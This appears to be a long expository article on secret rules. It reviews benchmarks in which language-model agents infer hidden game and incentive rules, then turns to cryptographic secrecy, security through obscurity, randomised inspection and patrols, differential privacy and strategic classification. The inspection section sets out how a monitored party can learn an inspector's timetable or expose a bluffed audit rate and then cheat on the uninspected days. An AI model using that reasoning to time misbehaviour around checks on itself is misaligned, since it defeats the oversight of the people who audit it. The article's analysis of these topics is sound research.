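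*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) found a similar gap in a game about coloured blocks. A player starts with two pictures, one that fits a hidden rule and one that doesn't. The rule might be that the number of pieces is odd, or that a pyramid touches an upright piece. The player designs a new scene, predicts whether it fits and sees the answer. After a correct prediction, the player may guess the rule, and gets a counterexample if the guess is wrong. The game ends when the player finds the rule or has seen 30 examples.

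The researchers tested three kinds of agent built on GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, and on three models from 2026. One kind kept a set of candidate rules and weighted each by how well it explained the examples. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, this agent predicted 80.7% of scenes correctly but found the rule in only 15.7% of games. The best language-model agents of any kind found it in 35.7%. Nineteen people each played up to six of the 28 games. They won 73.3% of their games, although they predicted only 53.9% of scenes correctly.

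People may have predicted so badly partly because they chose harder scenes. A player who is sure how a test will turn out learns almost nothing from it, so one who is right only half the time may be choosing tests that distinguish between the remaining rules. But a low score can also reflect confusion. The simplest agent, which just prompted the model, predicted only 36.2% of scenes correctly with GPT-5.6 Terra and won about a third of its games.

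The same gap can appear when a model infers a rule from reading examples instead of from its own attempts. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of adventure games called HERO'S JOURNEY, in which a warrior must choose a weapon to defeat a guardian. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role. In one version, the class determines the weapon's size and the role determines its colour. The model reads accounts of earlier warriors that contain enough information to identify the rule, then has to buy the right weapon for a new guardian. In other versions, the hidden rule adds a step to the quest, such as a ritual before the purchase.

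The score for a solved game depends on how many attempts it took. If trying every option would take n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency score is (n/t − 1)/(n − 1). With nine options, success on the first attempt scores 1 and success on the third scores 0.25. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule. Seven people beat the strongest of six models by an average of 13% on the efficiency score and 30% on stating the rule. All six models were available by June 2026. Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly efficiently even when they could hardly state the rule.

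Zheng and colleagues then varied how many examples two of the models saw. In several games, scores rose until there were just enough examples to identify the rule and did not improve when the researchers doubled that number. This is good evidence that the models were using the rule. In one game, though, scores peaked earlier and then fell, matching the success rate of a player who picks a weapon at random from the examples, so the models were probably copying weapons from the examples.

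Copying may be all that a newcomer to the pool needs, at least until the rule changes.

### Tests that reveal less than random ones

In the pool, the best first request reveals one bit about the cut-off. A request picked at random from 1 to 100 reveals about 0.72 bits on average, so random testing is a fairly good baseline.

The language-model agents in *Playing ZendoWorld* chose scenes that were less informative than random ones. The researchers estimated how many bits of uncertainty about the rule each new scene would remove. Random scenes averaged 0.39 bits, while the best of the three agents averaged 0.25 and the other two stayed below 0.2. A search program that already knew what kinds of rule were possible averaged 0.54. In this comparison, the agents used GPT-5.6 Terra and read exact descriptions of the scenes, so misreading a picture could not explain the results.

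The agents often reused earlier scenes, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Players may also choose safe tests because they have to predict a result correctly before they can state a rule. The estimates also depend on how the researchers assigned probabilities to the possible rules. Still, the agent that weighed ten candidate scenes against its own list of rules did not consistently beat the agents that asked the model for a scene. Its list may have been too poor to show which scenes were worth trying.

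Running more tests does not necessarily help. In Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a model handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare and chooses one of four responses to each, from mild to strong. A hidden rule sets how much each response earns, based on some of the facts of the case. Between batches, the model can invent cases and see what each response would earn. Forcing models to test more raised the average number of different tests from 33.9 to 53.8, but performance fell by 2 points. When the researchers instead let the models keep the record of past cases, which the standard version removes, performance rose by 9.4 points on average, which suggests that the models can learn from evidence they fail to collect themselves.

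In *ODYSSEYARENA*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses over longer games. They tested models from 2025 and earlier on four kinds of task, allowing 120 or 200 steps. In one, the player has to turn on all the lights, but switching one can change others through hidden connections. In another, share prices follow hidden factors plus random noise. The table compares people with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model overall, averaged over several attempts.

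| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on all the lights | 81.7% solved | 44.2% solved |
| Trade shares | 92.6% profit | 67.7% profit |
| Run a power grid | 25.0% solved | 30.0% solved |
| Repair a software project | 77.5% solved | 65.8% solved |

The leading models solved nearly every puzzle in the lights game when they were given the rules, so finding the rules was the hard part. Xu and colleagues read 47 of Gemini's failures. In 38, the model settled on a poor strategy without properly testing alternatives. In 27, it failed to use evidence it had already seen, and in 13 it kept repeating actions that did not work. Poor planning contributed to only two.

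A second model can help an agent out of such loops. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) paired an "actor" with a "thinker" in a system called TTExplore. The tasks include household games with unstated rules, such as a ban on holding two objects at once, and a player that breaks one may be told only that nothing happened. Every six steps, the thinker reads the whole record, suggests which hidden rule might explain recent failures and proposes a new plan. It was trained to do this with reinforcement learning, but its weights stayed fixed during the tests.

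The thinker raised the average scores of two small models from 2024 across five kinds of game, by about 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19 for Llama 3 8B. Llama's score in the household games rose from 32 to 63 out of 100. The gains were smaller in games unlike those the thinker had trained on, at nearly 10 points for Llama. An agent that looks unable to find a rule may therefore need only an occasional review of its own record.

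### Rules that change without notice

*AdaExploreBench* also tests what happens when a designer changes the rule without telling the model. Partway through each series of cases, one of the facts that matter is replaced by another, and a second fact starts to count in the opposite direction. The model can notice the change only from its earnings or by repeating old tests.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models in 256 such series, using a scale on which random choices score 0 and the best possible choices score 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, and GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's newer models in autumn 2026, scored 61.9. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 8.1. Six of the eight models had learned enough before the change for their scores to fall after it. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change, and by the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier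 level.

The models often failed to notice what had changed. In 36% of the series where the comparison was possible, they described the rule identically before and after the change. They were better at noticing that a new fact mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. A borrower who has learned that a long credit history helps might be similarly slow to notice that a lender has started counting it against applicants.

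This is some evidence that designers can partly restore a rule's secrecy by changing it, though the effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. The standard test removes past cases from the model's context, whereas real customers can keep every bill and refusal. Keeping the records helped most models but made Qwen3.8-27B worse, apparently because it relied on old evidence without checking whether it still held. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same whether or not the rule changed.

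### Keeping the rule as a program

The results so far come mostly from models that keep what they have learned as ordinary text. A more demanding method is to write the suspected rule as a computer program and check it against every recorded outcome. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a system that has a language model do this in four steps:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
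2. The system runs the program on the full record and lists every wrong prediction.
3. The model uses the program as a simulator to look for a good plan or a useful experiment.
4. The system carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first surprise.

DiG-bench is a set of 70 text games that Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) designed to test the discovery of rules in isolation. A player sees a short string of characters and a few possible actions, but not the rules or the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals. Many games include a sandbox where the player can experiment freely.

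Between May and August 2026, Battleday and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 won 50 of 70 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. Gemini won 69 when they gave it a short description of each game's rules but no advice on strategy. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. This comparison favors people, because the players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts and different people could win different games. On levels that both completed, Gemini used about as many steps as people did.

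GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month later, did much better. In a basic setup, it won 11, 16 and 19 of the 21 public games at medium, high and maximum reasoning effort. With Schema, it won 19, 20 and all 21. At medium effort, the model lost 96 lives in the basic setup and 34 with Schema.

Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on ten hard visual games, using Claude Opus 4.8. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with ordinary notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the check against past outcomes lowered it to 62.3%. In one game without that check, the model revised its program to fit the current level, and the program's agreement with the whole record fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Letting a plan continue after an unexpected outcome lowered the score most, to 52.4%.

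A program can match every past outcome and still be wrong about actions that nobody has tried, because checking it against those outcomes corrects only the mistakes that conflict with them.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, shows most clearly how quickly models have improved. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, and games in the public set have between six and ten levels. The player has up to seven actions but isn't told what they do, which objects it controls or how to win.

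*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines beating the benchmark as matching people's *action efficiency*, the number of actions they need in a game they have never seen. If people need h actions on a level and a model needs a, the model gets (h/a)² of the credit. A model that takes twice as many actions therefore gets only 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. This rule penalises exploration heavily, whereas DiG-bench doesn't penalise it within the step limit. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

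Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored under 1% when ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In late July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2% for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same month, scored 7.8% in the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

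That setup discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old context instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that comparisons are fair when every model uses a common setup without company-specific settings. It has since adopted two setups and reports their results separately. The *Standard* setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* setup also allows the company's own tools for managing context, such as those that preserve reasoning outsiders can't read.

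GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best scores as 62.7% on the Standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably both on adapted setups.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
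|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The early scores probably understated how well models could find rules. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out again why it made the previous move. Xu and colleagues also left earlier reasoning out of their prompts, which may account for some of the gap between people and models in *ODYSSEYARENA*. Models also had trouble seeing the grid. When Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took.

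The later scores leave little doubt that the best models can learn these rules efficiently. On the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were and which moves had to come next. In another setup, where it could run programs, it wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of how the guards moved and a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

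Schema produced a similar improvement on the 25 public games with an older model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool and 99.2% with Schema, using 57% as many actions as people. A designer who tests only one model in one setup could therefore badly misjudge how safe a secret is, even before the next model comes out.

### From puzzles to institutions

Most of the differences between these games and secret rules in institutions make the games easier. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. In such a game, one unexpected result disproves a suspected rule, and Schema relies on this when it looks for a program that matches the whole record. If the pool's software gave the wrong answer one time in ten, a program with the correct cut-off would have only a 0.5% chance of matching 50 outcomes in a row. The model would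 have to accept some mismatches, so it could keep a slightly wrong rule for a long time.

The games were also designed to be solvable, and their makers tested them on people or checked by computer that a solution existed. A lender has no reason to make its scoring method discoverable, and the method may have no short description. The outcomes that customers see may also not be enough to tell some institutional rules apart.

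Mistakes usually have minor consequences in these games, because a player can restart a level or experiment in a sandbox. The power-grid task in *ODYSSEYARENA* is closer to a pool that expels teams, since repeated shortages or overspending end the game. Only three of the models succeeded at it, and people solved it only a quarter of the time. The task's difficulty may explain that result as much as the penalty does, but the result is still a reason not to assume that success in games that allow retries will carry over to settings with harsher penalties.

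In other ways, an institution's rules are easier to work out. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal as well as the rules, but a loan applicant already knows she wants the loan. Customers can share what they learn, and many firms explain at least part of how their rules work. An agent in the pool also only needs to find a request that works, not the complete rule.

Perhaps the most important difference is that an institution has other participants. In these games a player acts alone, and no designer watches how it explores. An institution may refuse a request because of the rule, because a rival's request arrived first, or because a manager noticed the testing and changed the limit. *AdaExploreBench* comes closest to a concealed incentive rule, because its hidden rule determines earnings and changes without notice. But its models act alone, know the four possible forms of the rule,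 and can see what every response to a test case would have earned. Kang's players did face each other without seeing their payoffs, but they had a list of candidate payoff tables that included the true one.

None of these experiments tests several language-model agents under the same undisclosed incentive rule for many rounds, with noisy outcomes and a designer who can respond. They are therefore only indirect evidence about what would happen in the pool. A direct test could run the pool for a hundred days with ten agents, a secret cut-off and software that makes occasional mistakes. Researchers could compare these agents' requests with those of ten others told the cut-off at the start, then repeat the experiment with a manager who could change the cut-off.

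## Which secrets survive repeated use

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that many ingenious tricks will do if a few people need a cipher for a short time. But a cipher that serves a whole army indefinitely must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key should be secret, and its users should be able to change it whenever they like.

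Kerckhoffs reasoned that a cipher's tables, codebooks and machines pass through many hands, so an army risks losing them in every battle. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help the Spanish retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to accept only a method that it could teach openly and that its neighbours could copy.

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that the enemy knows the system, an assumption he called "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". A designer who assumes this can still keep her method secret, as long as she would lose nothing important if it leaked. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the idea to security in general. Any secret may leak, so a designer should keep few secrets and make each one easy to replace.

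### Why a key outlasts a method

A common kind of key is 128 bits long and has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying half of them at a trillion per second would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years. The computing pool's cut-off, by contrast, has 100 possible values.

Having many possible values doesn't by itself keep a secret safe. If a hidden cut-off could be any of 2¹²⁸ whole numbers, a team could find it in 128 requests by halving the range each time. A well-made key is much harder to find because a wrong guess rules out only the value guessed.

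Older ciphers lacked this property. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another throughout a message, and there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do it. But common letters stay common. Kerckhoffs solved a French example by assuming that the most frequent symbol stood for *e* and working outwards from short words. Shannon estimated how much text an enemy needs by dividing the size of the key by the redundancy of the language, which measures how predictable its letters are. In decimal digits, the key has a size of about 27 and English has a redundancy of about 0.7 per letter, so about 38 letters are enough. (Shannon's own answer was 30, because he put the size of the key at 20, an error corrected in a preface that the cryptologists' association IACR published.)

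Shannon also defined *perfect secrecy*, under which an enemy who intercepts a message considers every possible meaning as likely as before. Suppose the pool's manager sends a colleague the day's cut-off by adding a random number and dropping any hundreds. If the cut-off is 60 and the random number is 85, the sum is 145 and she sends 45. The random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so an eavesdropper who sees 45 learns nothing about the cut-off. But if she uses 85 again the next day to send a cut-off of 70, she sends 55, and the eavesdropper can tell that the cut-off rose by 10 or fell by 90. *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* recounts that Soviet agencies reused keys in this way, which let codebreakers in the VENONA project read some of their messages. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages, so the users have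 to produce new key as fast as they send text.

Most modern systems accept a weaker guarantee and use one short key many times. They rely on outputs that look random to anybody who lacks the key. The best-known method, AES, has been a public standard since 2001. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* discusses a new attack on a version weakened to seven rounds of scrambling. The full version has at least ten rounds and had withstood every serious attack when the article appeared. Nobody has proved that it is unbreakable, so a designer should be ready to replace the method as well as the key.

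The pool's cut-off can't imitate these outputs, because teams have to find out whether they got their machines.

A key is also easy to replace because it doesn't determine who should have access. If the manager changes the lock on her office, the same people are still entitled to enter, but changing the cut-off from 60 to 40 changes who gets machines.

Kerckhoffs thought an army must be able to change its keys, but he warned against counting on it to do so throughout a long campaign. Some of his contemporaries thought a cipher needed to resist for only three or four hours, since military orders soon go out of date and the army could always change the key. He replied that a message from a besieged town may matter for much longer, and that an enemy who has solved one message can instantly read every other message sent with that key. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie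 Militaire*, think modern readers often forget his requirement that keys be changeable.

### The case for some obscurity

*Security through obscurity* is protection that depends on opponents not knowing how a system works. Most security engineers dislike it, but it has some serious defenders.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, compares a key to a poker player's cards and a method to the player's habits. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, defenders assume that attackers know their habits and hide only the cards. Pavlovic treats security as a game of incomplete information, in which neither side knows the other's habits, and points out that real attackers have limited time and ingenuity. A child-proof lock, for example, usually has no key and works because toddlers can't figure out the mechanism. Defenders can also study attackers, for example by leaving out bait and watching who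 takes it. In Pavlovic's toy model, a defender who does this eventually wins, though Pavlovic assumes that the attacker takes every bait.

Pavlovic's example of this kind of protection is the DVD. Every encrypted disc has to carry its own key, or nobody could play it, so the protection depends on buyers not knowing where to look. He writes that this obscurity wears out now and then, and that the industry restores it with new features or lawsuits. The encryption was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key in 18 seconds.

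In a 2004 article, the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to establish when disclosure improves security and when secrecy does (summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*). His model compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. An army gains little from telling the world about a hidden minefield, because it can warn its own soldiers through the chain of command. A company whose software runs on millions of strangers' computers can't warn its users privately, so public disclosure may be the only way to get them to protect themselves.

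In this model, secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well against attackers who can probe a defence repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Swire argues that firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms are all easy to attack repeatedly. Dave Aitel (2004), a security specialist, went further in an email exchange, arguing that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that the program may be running on someone else's machine, which the attacker can access only occasionally.

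Swire uses L for how much an attacker learns from each attack, which is roughly the number of bits an outcome leaks. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack objected that L is hard to estimate and that a designer who sets it too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate, but thought surveillance was a clear exception because it depends on the targets not knowing the listener's methods.

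Obscurity can be a sensible addition to a defence that would work without it. Suppose breaking into a system takes 100 hours and finding it takes another two. Hiding the system adds 2% to the first intruder's time. If that intruder tells others where it is, they skip the two-hour search but still need 100 hours to break in. If finding the system were the only difficulty, anyone told its location could get in immediately.

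Even this extra layer may have a drawback, because obscurity also puts off people who would report a flaw. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose between studying an open system and a closed one. Suppose studying the closed system costs 10 and studying the open one costs nothing. Fewer people study the closed system, so a hacker has a 50% chance of being the first to find a flaw there, against 25% in the open one. A malicious hacker who could sell a flaw for 100 picks the closed system, expecting to make 40 from it and 25 from the open one. An honest hacker, to whom a find is worth 20 in satisfaction and reputation, picks the open system, expecting 5 from it and 0 from the closed one.

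Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, honest ones are more likely to find a flaw first in an open system than in a closed one. If very large rewards are also more common among malicious hackers, malicious hackers are more likely to find a flaw first in the closed system. The proof requires that studying an open system cost some honest hackers nothing. In the simplest version of the model, a closed system may be safer if it is so costly to study that nobody tries. The model covers only who finds a flaw first, not what happens once everybody knows about it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* finds that full disclosure of a flaw makes attacks start earlier and spread faster, although their total volume stays the same. Opening a system to honest researchers is therefore easier to justify than publishing each flaw before anyone can fix it.

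### Inspecting at random

An inspector can tell everyone how often she checks and still keep them from knowing when. Suppose a team gains 10 by running a forbidden job on a day without an inspection and loses 90 if the manager inspects. If she inspects with probability q, the team expects

10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q.

At 10% the team breaks even, and at 11% it loses an average of 1 each time. Even a team that has watched her for ten years can't tell whether she will inspect tomorrow, because she draws a new secret every morning.

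If she instead inspects every tenth day and keeps the timetable secret, a team can guess the pattern after two or three inspections. It can then run forbidden jobs on the other nine days and gain 90 every ten days, even though she inspects just as often. Picking one day at random out of every ten only partly solves this, because a team is safe for the rest of the ten days once the inspection is over. On average 4.5 days remain, so a team that waits for the inspection gains an average of 45 every ten days without any risk. To prevent this, she has to make a separate random draw each day and accept that she will sometimes inspect two days running.

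*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) notes that a random schedule creates no surprise if the auditor discloses the dates in advance. But hiding the rate of inspection may be a mistake. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), agents respond to the rate they believe, which may be lower than the true one. If a manager secretly inspects on 12% of days but her teams think she inspects on 5%, they will behave as if the rate were 5%.

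She could announce a 10% rate and inspect on only 2% of days, but outcomes would reveal the bluff. The firm in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) learns its inspector's capacity from whether audits occur. In the pool, there is about a 1% chance of 44 days without an inspection if the true rate is 10%, and about a 41% chance if it is 2%. After those 44 days, a team that started out thinking the two rates equally likely would put the odds that she was bluffing at more than 40 to 1.

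Repetition can also help the inspector. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a firm's 20 safeguards each year and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any safeguard she checks. Her chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one year. Over three years it rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, because the fault stays in place while she draws a new sample each year. An inspector who misses some violations has to inspect more often. If the pool's manager noticed only 80% of the forbidden jobs she inspected, she would have to inspect on more than 12.5% of days.

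In theory, inspecting one day in a thousand would deter teams just as well if they lost 10,000 when caught, but a mistaken accusation would then be ruinous. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* warns that a firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations has reason to keep raising the penalty and inspecting less often.

Random inspection also depends on the inspector keeping to the rate she published. If that rate deters all cheating, each inspection seems to waste a morning, and she may be tempted to skip it. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the equilibrium when she can't commit. She inspects with a probability equal to the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. Here the penalty is 100, because it wipes out the gain of 10 and takes another 90, so the rate is again 10%. The share of teams that cheat depends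 only on her own costs and rewards, so doubling the penalty would halve the inspection rate to 5% without reducing cheating. She can commit to the published rate by letting software make the draw and publishing a record that shows she followed it.

### Patrols that assume someone is watching

Police and soldiers face a similar problem when they have several places to protect. In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and an attacker who knows these probabilities picks the best target. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which an attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. Suppose the police have one patrol for two terminals. Terminal A has these payoffs, while an attacker at terminal B gains only 10 if it is unguarded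 and loses 10 if it is guarded.

| Where the patrol goes | Attacker's average gain at A | Attacker's average gain at B |
|---|---|---|
| A every day | −10 | 10 |
| A or B with equal probability | 10 | 0 |
| A with probability 2/3, otherwise B | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The weighted draw cuts the attacker's best average gain from 10 to 3.3, even though the attacker knows the weights. Changing the weights can't reduce the gain further, because guarding one terminal more often leaves the other more exposed.

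Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system of this kind, called ARMOR, in August 2007 to place road checkpoints and plan canine patrols. By January 2009 they had inspected 285,589 vehicles at its checkpoints. Jain and colleagues note that people are bad at making random schedules and easily fall into patterns. Milind Tambe, the computer scientist who led the project, argued in *Security from chaos* (2008) that terrorists who obtained the software and all its inputs would still have to predict the equivalent of 50 dice rolls.

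Measuring how well this works is hard because attacks on airports are rare. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that police seized more firearms and drugs after ARMOR arrived and kept using it for ten years, but the increase could have other causes. Better evidence comes from a 21-day trial on the Los Angeles rail network in 2013, in which patrols scheduled by a related system caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual patrols. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers' schedules. Catching more people suggests that evaders found the patrols harder to avoid, but it doesn't prove that the patrols deterred anyone.

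In the model, attackers have watched long enough to know the probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes legitimate doubts about whether this is always true, but it is at least the cautious assumption for a defender who expects repeated use.

### Rationing what each outcome reveals

A designer who can't redraw her secret can limit how much each outcome reveals about it. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced a precise way to do this in 2006. A randomised procedure M satisfies *differential privacy* with parameter ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

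P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

An output can therefore change an observer's odds between the two databases by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so an observer who starts with even odds can become at most 52.5% confident in either database. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows for rare outputs that reveal more.

The guarantee weakens with use, at a rate that the designer can calculate in advance. Under *simple composition*, the values of ε add up, so 100 outcomes at 0.1 each cost a total of 10. That total would allow the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. But this could happen only if nearly all the outcomes pointed the same way, and random noise makes them point in different directions. *Advanced composition* takes account of this. For k outcomes, the total is

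ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. The odds can then change by a factor of about 550, apart from the small allowance for δ.

| Outcomes at ε = 0.1 | Simple composition | Advanced composition, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

Both figures are upper limits, so the designer can use the smaller one. Advanced composition gives the smaller figure after about 35 outcomes. It slows the loss of protection but doesn't stop it. A designer who wants the total to stay at 1 over 100 outcomes can allow only about 0.018 for each, and each outcome needs correspondingly more noise. Once the total reaches 1, she has to stop answering or find a new secret.

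This works well when the secret is about one member of a large group. Suppose the manager publishes the total number of hours the pool grants each day and wants to hide any single team's request, which can change the total by at most 100. For ε = 0.1, the standard method adds random noise with an average size of 100/0.1, or 1,000 hours. That is an error of about 0.25% if 10,000 teams use 400,000 hours, but if ten teams use 400 hours, the average error is 2.5 times the true total, which makes the published figure useless.

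Noise works much less well for hiding the cut-off. To protect the cut-off at ε = 0.1 per request, the pool's software would have to give the wrong answer 47.5% of the time, so it would hand out machines almost at random. Noise in the daily total would not hide a lower cut-off from 10,000 teams either, because the lower cut-off would reduce the total by far more than 1,000 hours. A rule affects everybody, so its effects stay visible through noise that hides any one person.

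### Changing the rule before agents learn it

The manager could instead replace the cut-off before the teams can find it. A single team needs up to seven requests, but nine teams that share their answers need only two days. On a platform with thousands of customers, the safe period might be a few minutes.

The new rule also has to differ enough from the old one. If the cut-off is 60 and the teams know it never moves by more than 5, the next one has only 11 possible values, and they can find it in four requests. But a designer who thinks 60 is about right has no good reason to move it to 15.

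Suppose she draws a cut-off of 50, 60 or 70 hours at random each morning. Within a few weeks the teams have seen all three. They can't predict the next one, but a request for 50 hours always succeeds, so they can ask for 50 every day whether they need it or not. Requests for 60 and 70 hours yield only 40 and about 23 hours on average. To make a padded request for 50 risky, she has to include some cut-offs below 50, and then a team that really needs 50 hours will sometimes go without. The teams eventually learn the odds of each cut-off, so drawing it at random helps her only if she would be content for them to know those odds.

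Rotation also makes decisions less consistent. A team that asks for 55 hours may get them on Monday and get nothing on Tuesday because the cut-off is lower, although its work hasn't changed. Random inspections also treat people unequally, but an inspection takes only a little of an honest team's time, while a low cut-off leaves it without machines for the day. Rotation makes explanations less useful too. If a lender tells a refused customer what would have changed the result, the advice may be out of date by the time she applies again.

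Frequent changes can also favour the wrong agents. A large borrower or a broker who applies every day can track a changing rule, but a family that applies for one mortgage in ten years can't. Each new version needs testing, and a designer in a hurry may introduce mistakes worse than the gaming she wanted to prevent. Even a successful change may help only briefly. For example, the language models that Wang and colleagues tested partly recovered from an unannounced change.

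### Rules that are safe when everyone knows them

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a rule that gives agents no reason to misbehave even when they know it completely. The classic example is the *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose the pool auctions a block of machine-hours, and one team values it at 60. If the highest rival bid is 50, the team wins with any bid above 50, pays 50 and gains 10. Bidding 55 instead of 60 wouldn't lower the price, and bidding 45 would lose the block. If the highest rival bid is 70, the team would have to bid more than 70 to win, and would then pay 70 for something it values at 60. Whatever the others bid, the team can't do better than bidding 60, so learning their bids would give it no reason to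 change its own.

If the winner paid its own bid, the same spy would be valuable, because the team could bid 51 and keep 9. Goethe's publisher profited from this kind of leak.

The second-price rule is safe against learning by the bidders, but it has other weaknesses. Two teams that value the block at 60 and 50 could lower the price by agreeing that the team with the lower value will stay out. A dishonest manager who has seen the bids could invent one at 59, so bidders need some way to check that the second-highest bid was real. If a team wants several blocks, charging it the highest losing bid for each may reward it for asking for fewer, so the manager would need a more complicated pricing rule.

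When the auction is repeated, the teams again have a reason to hide how much they value the block. A team that bids honestly every day reveals that it values the block at 60, and the manager could respond by setting a minimum price of 59. A team that foresees this may bid less from the start, like the buyers who refuse a good price so that the seller will offer a better one. The manager can remove this incentive by publishing the minimum price in advance and committing not to base it on a team's own past bids.

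Doval and Smolin's calibrated rules meet a similar standard, since agents would still report truthfully after learning what each option brings. Such rules are harder to find when the designer can't charge for what she allocates, or when the people she regulates would rather avoid her. A tax agency, for example, can't auction exemptions from audit, but it can publish how often it checks returns at random and keep secret only which returns are selected.

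## Does secrecy reduce gaming? Opaque classifiers and bank stress tests

Few rules are as safe to publish as a second-price auction. A team that knows the computing pool's cut-off can ask for 60 machine-hours when it needs 20, and a borrower who knows how a lender scores applications can adjust whatever the lender measures. So a designer may want to keep her rule secret until agents learn it, even if she accepts that they eventually will. Whether secrecy helps her depends on how agents behave while they know only part of the rule, and on whether full knowledge would defeat its purpose.

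### Sorting people who can change how they look

A *classifier* is a rule that uses measurable features to sort people into groups, such as borrowers to approve and borrowers to refuse. *Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects can spend effort or money to change their features and get a better result. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) gives the example of an applicant who holds several credit cards to improve her chances of getting a bank loan, although the cards have nothing to do with whether she will repay.

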